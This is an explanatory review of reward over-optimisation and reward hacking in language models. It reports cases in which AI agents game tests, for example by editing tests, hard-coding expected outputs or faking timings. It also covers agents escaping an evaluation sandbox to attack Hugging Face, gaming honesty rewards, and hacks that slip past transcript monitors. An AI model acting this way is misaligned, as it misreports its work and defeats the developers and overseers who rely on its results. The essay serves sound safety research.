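More comparisons make a better proxy, so a developer with more data should be able to optimise harder. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much harder. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows between the policy and its starting point.

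In the mathematical model behind this, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, the starting policy picks answers without regard to quality, and only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits then apply.

The divergence budget limits how much reward a policy can gain. Excellent answers are rare, and a policy has to move away from its starting point to produce them often. Picking the best of n answers uses about ln n nats of divergence. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of n answers scores about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and no policy with a budget of K nats can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations.

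The data also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, so even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best of those. The gain is therefore at most √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, however large the budget.

Suppose p is 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, the data limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and a budget of 7.6 nats is enough to reach it. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.45 standard deviations and the matching budget is 9.9 nats. Ten times as much labelling therefore raises the best possible gain by about 14% and the budget needed to reach it by 2.3 nats. The researchers also construct a procedure that comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when the data and budget are large.

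Their practical rule is that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. If it grows more slowly, the developer misses improvements that the comparisons would support, and if it grows faster, the policy risks over-optimising. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers can't calculate the right budget from the formula. The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works on one dataset to suit a larger one. Even then, the theory assumes that the policy uses its divergence efficiently, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does not.

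The researchers tested the law in the experiment described earlier, with a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people and much smaller proxies. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, used the proxy to choose the best of up to that many, and recorded the highest average gain according to the large judge. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the predicted curve, the square root of the logarithm of M, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak as the data grew. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so this test doesn't distinguish between them, while the square root of M explained only 80.3%. With larger proxies and error-free labels, the predicted curve fit significantly better than the plain logarithm. When the researchers made the labels noisy, which changed about a third of them, the fits dropped to around 95%.

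These results are good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly. They are weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the fits describe how high the peak is, not how many nats it takes to reach it. The researchers also did not train any policy, but chose among sampled answers or reweighted them to imitate the result of training.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard for proxy rewards. A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round.

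In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. But a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. It can reward a better and a worse plan equally, but it never rewards the worse one more.

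This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, while another cleans only the attic, 50% of the time. The proxy values them at 0.4 and 0.5, so it ranks the second higher, but their true values to the owner are 1.4 and 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that can randomise, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help. A language model samples its output at random, so no useful simplification of what people want can be unhackable in this sense.

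The theorem shows that a harmful step exists but doesn't show that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict, partly because it counts cases that hardly matter. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable because solving climate change would earn the robot little proxy reward but a great deal of true reward, even though training would never come across that behaviour. They conclude that developers should train policies on learned rewards in a controlled setting and then check the policies before deployment, without assuming that a high reward means a good policy.

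*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and reward hacking occurs only when an optimised policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In the best-of-n table, over-optimisation begins after 148 samples, but reward hacking in this sense would begin only after 24 million. A designer has a better chance of meeting this looser standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback meets it, under the assumptions of its model.

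Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The experiments involved no language models, so the percentage is weak evidence about chatbots, but the results show that a proxy can be wrong without causing a decline.

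Their explanation is geometric. For example, suppose an answer has limited space, so that twice its accuracy plus its polish can't exceed 10. The designer wants accuracy, but the proxy reward is accuracy plus 0.6 times polish. A policy that starts at zero on both and follows the steepest rise in the proxy improves both until it reaches the limit, with an accuracy of 3.85 and a proxy reward of 5.23. From there, it can increase the proxy only by giving up accuracy for polish. By the end, the proxy reward has risen another 15%, to 6, and accuracy has fallen to zero.

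The geometry also suggests when to stop training. If the designer knows roughly how far the true reward can differ from the proxy, training can continue as long as each move would improve every reward within that range. In the example, it would stop when the answer runs out of space. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method avoids the decline. It always did so in their experiments, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The loss in the example is similar, since the policy stops at an accuracy of 3.85 when 5 was possible. A developer who can't measure the intended objective may also have little idea how far the proxy is from it.

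### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers for which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. This depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are light-tailed if they become rarer at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they do so more slowly.

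Suppose that once in a million attempts, the starting policy produces an answer that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points. A new policy produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 10 points, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.008 points, which is negligible next to the 10-point gain.

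If errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little divergence, and without improving in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed, an answer with a very large error might have a probability of e^−1000, and producing it 1% of the time would take about 9.9 nats of divergence. If light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes true quality grow without limit.

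In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues' result is an example of the weak form, because the policy ends up about as good as it began.

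Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from its starting point by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is reassuring for those two models, though future sources of reward may have heavier tails. The proof also shows only that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, and training may not find them.

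Kwa and colleagues think that in practice a reward model's errors are not independent of quality. The experiments of Gao and colleagues support this, because the gold score fell when it should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent. So the typical danger for a reward model is probably a systematic mistake, such as overrating length, that grows as the policy moves away from familiar answers, rather than a rare text with an absurd score.

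### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

A KL penalty does less to prevent that kind of mistake than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, they found that at a given distance from its starting point, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other runs, though they caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

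A penalty can also measure the wrong kind of distance. It usually compares the probabilities of single actions, but a small change in those can lead an agent into very different situations. According to Kwa and colleagues, *Correlated Proxies* instead proposed penalising changes in how often the agent reaches each situation. Heavy-tailed errors would defeat that penalty too, but capping the reward would remove those errors.

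A developer can also train several reward models and look for disagreement. Suppose three models give a padded answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and a sound one 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first model alone scores the padded answer higher. The average is slightly higher for the sound answer, 0.67 to 0.63, and the lowest score is much higher, 0.6 to 0.2. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better, they will all score the padded answer too highly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites several studies in which such ensembles helped, though one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

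Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, which means scoring an answer lower when there is little evidence about it. The same review of earlier work describes a proof that a policy trained on a reward model's best estimates can fail where one trained on pessimistic estimates succeeds. The proof applies only when the comparisons cover the kinds of answer a good policy would give. Without such comparisons, a pessimistic reward discourages unfamiliar good answers as well as unfamiliar bad ones.

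Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, because people judge the answers that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × ln k

In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, with β = 0.5 and a peak gain of 1.36 at d = 2.7, four stages would add about 1.9 at the same distance. That would more than double the gain, which is probably an overestimate. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up, and the researchers expect it to fail when the stages get very short. Fresh labels also don't reduce the part of the error that is random from the start, and they bring back the cost of human judgement that the reward model was meant to avoid.

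### What a model judge leaves out

All these measurements of reward models use another model's scores as the ground truth, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Their gold model can show where a proxy departs from its labels, but not whether those labels match what people want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored the hand highly. One trained on ChatGPT's thumbs-up data would also have missed the problem with that data, because the users' ratings themselves favoured agreement.

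In that first experiment, the gold model and the proxies were also all versions of GPT-3, and models from one family may share mistakes that people would notice. The 2026 study used a judge from one family and proxies from another, which makes shared mistakes less likely, but it still lists tests with human preferences and real policy training as future work. With people as judges, quality could peak earlier than either experiment suggests.

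### Why runs with verifiers often drop the penalty

A KL penalty is less necessary in runs that use a verifier, which may be why Khatri and colleagues left it out and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a very weak one. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like the ones that people compared, but an answer key stays reliable because the right answer is the same however strange the reasoning before it. A reward that is always 0 or 1 also can't contain the enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about.

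The penalty also has drawbacks. The trainer has to run a reference model over every rollout, and the penalty holds the policy back in long runs, which are supposed to take it far from where it started. NVIDIA's team kept replacing the reference model partly for this reason. Without the penalty, clipping still limits how fast the policy changes. Gao and colleagues noticed that clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

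Wang and colleagues point out that a verifier is still a proxy. The policy that learned to output "Certainly" to an arithmetic checker was exploiting such a proxy.

A KL penalty would have been a poor defence against that. If a policy starts 1% of its answers with a certain word and training raises this to 100%, the KL divergence is about 4.6 nats. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1. Training a policy to solve a problem every time instead of 1% of the time also requires a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, so a coefficient large enough to prevent the trick would hold back the real improvement just as much.

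## Reward hacking in large models

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without accomplishing the task as intended. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes a typical example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

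### Hard cases

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as behaviour that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend.

| Behaviour | Reward hacking? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs | Yes | The code fails on every other input |
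| The model edits the tests so that its code passes | Yes | A pass no longer depends on the code |
| The model solves the task by a method nobody expected | No | The designer would accept the work |
| The designer asks for code that fits the description and passes every test, the two conflict, and the model passes the tests | Unclear | No code could do both |
| The model looks for an answer key that does not exist | An attempt at most | The search earns nothing |

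A solution should count as "unintended" if the designer would reject it after seeing exactly how the model did it. Being unforeseen isn't enough, because clever solutions that the designer would accept can also be unforeseen. METR warns that judging whether a solution is acceptable can take expert knowledge, because a clever optimisation and a brittle trick may look alike.

In practice, it can also be unclear whether breaking a rule is reward hacking. One METR task allowed models to use only a small set of operations. Models often used forbidden operations and scored very well, but METR could not tell whether they were exploiting weak enforcement or had lost track of the rule, so it left the task out of its count. In another task, models often tried to read answers that weren't there. METR counted those runs as reward hacking because training might have taught models to do this, so published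 rates sometimes include failed attempts.

Neither condition depends on what the model knows. The agent playing CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but a language model can often recognise that it is cheating. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

A model receives no reward during an evaluation, but METR still uses the term "reward hacking" for behaviour in evaluations because it assumes that training rewarded similar behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call such behaviour "specification gaming" when it happens outside training.

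### Related failures

Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking. Distinguishing these problems is useful because they need different fixes.

Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while over-optimisation describes how quality changes as optimisation continues. A model can hack a test at the first attempt, before anyone has optimised it against that test. Over-optimisation can also occur without cheating, as it does in best-of-n sampling.

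In goal misgeneralisation, the grader is correct but the policy has learned the wrong goal. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the exit of a building, and in training the exit is always behind a green door. In a new building, the agent walks through a green door into a cupboard. The grader correctly gives this a reward of 0, so changing the grader would not help, but training in more varied buildings might.

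Reward tampering is a kind of reward hacking in which the policy changes the grader, the information that reaches it or the recorded score. Editing the tests counts as tampering, but writing code that recognises the test inputs does not, because it leaves the tests intact. A developer can prevent the policy from editing the tests by making the files read-only, but the policy can still write code that recognises the inputs.

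### How often models do it

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs, and on one task it eventually happened in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder than the HCAST tasks, and METR used different software to run the model on them, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

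These counts are probably too low. METR looked for hacks by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On the same runs of an older Claude model, the first method found three hacks and the second found four, but only two were the same. If the methods missed hacks independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six, one more than the five they found together. Subtle hacks probably escape both methods, so the true number could be higher.

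METR also pays people for good scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts cheating without judging each case. The researchers changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require a function that identifies prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told each model to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so every pass violated the instructions.

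GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, when one value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench when one value was wrong. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks.

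Those rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they don't show how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks. But impossible tasks also occur by accident. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that rejected correct solutions, and a model given such a test has much the same choice between failing and cheating.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects rates of reward hacking in newer models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Transluce checked coding sessions with real users for false claims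 of success and attempts to weaken review, and rated nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

The reported rates are not comparable, so the rise from 0.7% to 80% does not establish a trend. METR's 0.7% is a share of all runs on a broad set of tasks, while its 80% is a share of attempts at one set of tasks that were unusually tempting to hack. Cursor's 63% counts only successful runs.

### One model, three time horizons

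Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

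METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, and on that basis the time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those runs raised it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

A hypothetical example shows how the rule for counting cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. Its time horizon is therefore below 20 hours, exactly 20 hours or above 20 hours, respectively.

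All three rules have problems. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but models may cheat on tasks they could do. Counting it as a success treats finding an answer as equal to working it out. Leaving it out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

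METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the evaluation, ExploitGym, measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its released products have. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program.

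OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

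METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to understand how the scorer worked, while OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a primary driver of the agents' behavior. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right flag. But they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores.

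By the definition above, this was an attempt at reward hacking that brought no reward. It occurred in an evaluation, not during training or in a product, but training seems to have contributed to it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of tools had become more common as training went on, and that rewards had reinforced them.

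METR based its conclusion about motive mainly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. To analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier training.

### The argument that scale makes it worse

Incidents like this lend weight to a broader argument about where reward hacking is heading:

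1. Graders contain errors that a policy can exploit.
2. More capable policies and longer training find more of these errors.
3. Developers don't repair the errors as fast as policies find them.
4. Reward hacking therefore gets worse as models and training runs grow.

Evidence on the first three claims varies in strength, and the usual remedies each address a different one.

### Errors in graders

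Reward models, unit tests and rubric judges contain exploitable errors, and so do the environments that companies use to train their best models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review in April flagged over 10% of the company's production training environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and wrong settings, so the share that a policy could exploit was presumably smaller. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that a policy doesn't always learn to exploit an error.

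Hiding the tests is one way to make errors harder to exploit. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. But scores on the original tasks also fell, because models, like programmers, use tests to find mistakes in their work. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored the scores. This restriction worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. However, models could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

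Hidden tests offer less protection during training. They can still contain errors, and if the policy happens to exploit one, the reward reinforces that behavior even though the policy never saw the test.

### Ability and longer training

Longer training gives a policy more chances to find an exploit. Suppose an exploit turns up by chance in one of every 100,000 attempts at a task. The probability that it appears at least once is about 1% over 1,000 attempts and about 95% over 300,000. If it is the only success in its group, GRPO gives it a large weight, so it soon becomes more common.

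In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with flawed proxy rewards in simulated control tasks and games. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones, and sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly once ability passed a threshold. The agents were small networks with no understanding of what their designers wanted.

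Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model works in sales and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The rate of specification gaming was 32% to 170% higher after training. Averaged over models, it rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the many programming tasks in the training.

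Part of that increase reflects ability, because some untrained models could not get far enough in a task to cheat. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, directly tested the effect of model size. They used small grid puzzles from 2017 in which the agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In a boat race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the track. Before training, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both measures. After training with GRPO, the two larger models earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones, because they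 kept stepping back and forth onto the same tile.

Completing laps would have earned about 50 points on both measures, so the policies were not maximising the visible reward. They found a mediocre exploit almost immediately and never tried the better route. More detailed rewards for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves did not solve the problem in the puzzles where the researchers tried them. This mechanism differs from the one in the argument, which assumes that more searching turns up more exploits. More searching might have helped these policies find the better route.

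Another puzzle has a shortcut that costs the agent points only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score counts the violation either way. The smallest models finished with hidden scores near zero. With 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached about 25 visible points and 10 hidden ones. With 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model still took the shortcut, but it also did much better at what the designers wanted. (Its training stopped before the scores had settled.)

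The researchers deliberately left the aim of each puzzle out of the prompts, so some of this behaviour may be confusion. When they tested a much larger model without training it on the puzzle, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 once they told it that its aim was to complete laps. A reasoning model of the same size scored 48 without being told the aim.

Comparisons of leading models are just as mixed. Rogero notes that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern, except that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (2026) found less hacking in more capable models. There is stronger evidence that hacks become more elaborate. OpenAI reports that most hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, but that they have become more complex as its models have become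 more capable.

The argument also leaves out that more capable models have less need to cheat. Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1 and a hack always works. If a model can solve the task honestly 20% of the time, hacking earns 0.8 more on average. If it can solve the task 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.1. On a fixed set of tasks, the advantage of hacking could therefore shrink as models improve, but developers also move on to harder tasks. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. The concentration of unsolved tasks in the Hugging Face incident also suggests that hacking is more likely when tasks are harder.

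Clearer instructions can make capable models cheat less, but the effect varies widely by model and benchmark. On contradictory tests from LiveCodeBench, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

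METR had less success with o3 on one RE-Bench task, which it ran 20 times with each prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

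With only 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could be due to chance. METR mostly told o3 what to avoid, whereas the most effective prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also gave the model something else to do. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect on SWE-bench when they let models hand a flawed task to a person. This cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

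Training would need to reward the model specifically for taking an exit of this kind. Under pass-or-fail grading, reporting a flawed test or answering "I don't know" earns no more than failing, while a successful hack earns more. Another approach is to remove the impossible tasks. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every cybersecurity challenge has a solution and to state in the prompt what the model may and may not do.

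### Repairs and falling rates

Anthropic's experience is the best public evidence on whether repairs keep up with reward hacking. The company noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards. Starting with that model, it built tools to monitor what its models learn during training. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty.

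By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and hacks and faulty settings were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

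This supports the claim that repairs fall behind, at least when a company expands training quickly. It also shows that a company can catch up if it stops for a month. In a later assessment, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Some visible rates of bad behaviour have fallen. In the same assessment, Anthropic simulated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulations, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures measure recklessness, not reward hacking, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

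A fall in the rate of detected reward hacking can mean that models hack less often or that monitors miss more hacks. Suppose a monitor detects 60% of hacks and flags 6% of runs, so the true rate is 10%. If it later flags 3%, the true rate may have halved to 5%, or it may still be 10% with the monitor detecting only 30% of hacks. METR therefore says it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems.

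Researchers can measure how much cheating a monitor misses by giving models impossible tasks, where every pass must involve cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, models that read the transcripts detected 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. Transcript review is therefore less effective on the longer tasks that developers increasingly use for training.

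Ordinary performance scores may not reveal reward hacking. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, researchers trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit them, for example by copying text to raise an automatic score or by overstating their confidence that an answer was correct. In some cases, their normal task performance stayed the same or improved as the exploit became more common. Because the researchers built the loopholes themselves, the study provides little evidence of how common such flaws are in real training.

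Developers could penalise the hacks a monitor finds, but this also rewards the hacks it misses, as happened when OpenAI penalised incriminating reasoning. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring program, without punishing the policy. The policy then gains nothing by hiding the hack from the monitor. But somebody has to confirm and fix each flaw, and at Anthropic this work fell behind.

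## What models learn when cheating is rewarded

A model rewarded for editing the tests in one programming task may learn only to edit tests in similar tasks, and repairing those tasks would then fix the problem. But the reward might also strengthen something broader, such as a readiness to break rules or a habit of working out what will score well, and this could affect the model's behaviour even in tasks whose tests have no flaws.

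### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward, though people often assume it must. Reward is a number that scales an update, and the update strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the rewarded action, whether or not that computation involved reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing its task, such as eating pizza, to doing the task without reward.

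As a point about definitions, this argument is hard to dispute, because nothing in the mathematics makes reward the goal of the trained model. Turner also predicted that trained agents would not come to value reward above all else. He reasoned that training can strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire already influences what the agent does. An untrained network has no concept of reward, so he expected other motives to develop first.

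That reasoning works less well for language models, whose training text describes graders, reinforcement learning and AI systems that seek high scores before they receive any reward. Turner has dropped this part of the argument and thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also denies that reward hacking refutes him. He argues that a model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found a bad way to complete the task, but hasn't tried to influence the reward signal itself.

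The opposing argument is that pursuing reward helps a model score well in almost every environment. Suppose a policy trains in 50 environments, each with a different flaw. Training reinforces a trick for one flaw in only one environment, but all 50 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make an argument of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They add that the habit may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as one that shares its designers' goals.

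### Reward-seeking and its neighbours

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on what a model thinks its grader will reward. A model is more reward-seeking the more these beliefs guide its actions. This is a weaker condition than Turner's. A reward-seeker may never touch the reward signal, and it may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The degree can also vary by setting, since a model might think about graders constantly in programming tasks and hardly at all in conversation.

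OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model. A model can reason this way without acting on it. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that reward-seeking does not imply reward hacking or metagaming, and that neither of those implies reward-seeking.

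| What the model does | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips difficult tests out of habit | Yes | No | No |
| Is honest because the task says that the grader rewards honesty | No | Yes | No |
| Wonders whether a hidden monitor is watching, then does what the user wants anyway | No | No | Yes |
| Guesses that there is a hidden grading script, finds it and satisfies the script instead of the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

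In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment, tested whether small forms of cheating lead to larger ones. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. The model first echoed users' political views and later altered a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, access it had never had in training.

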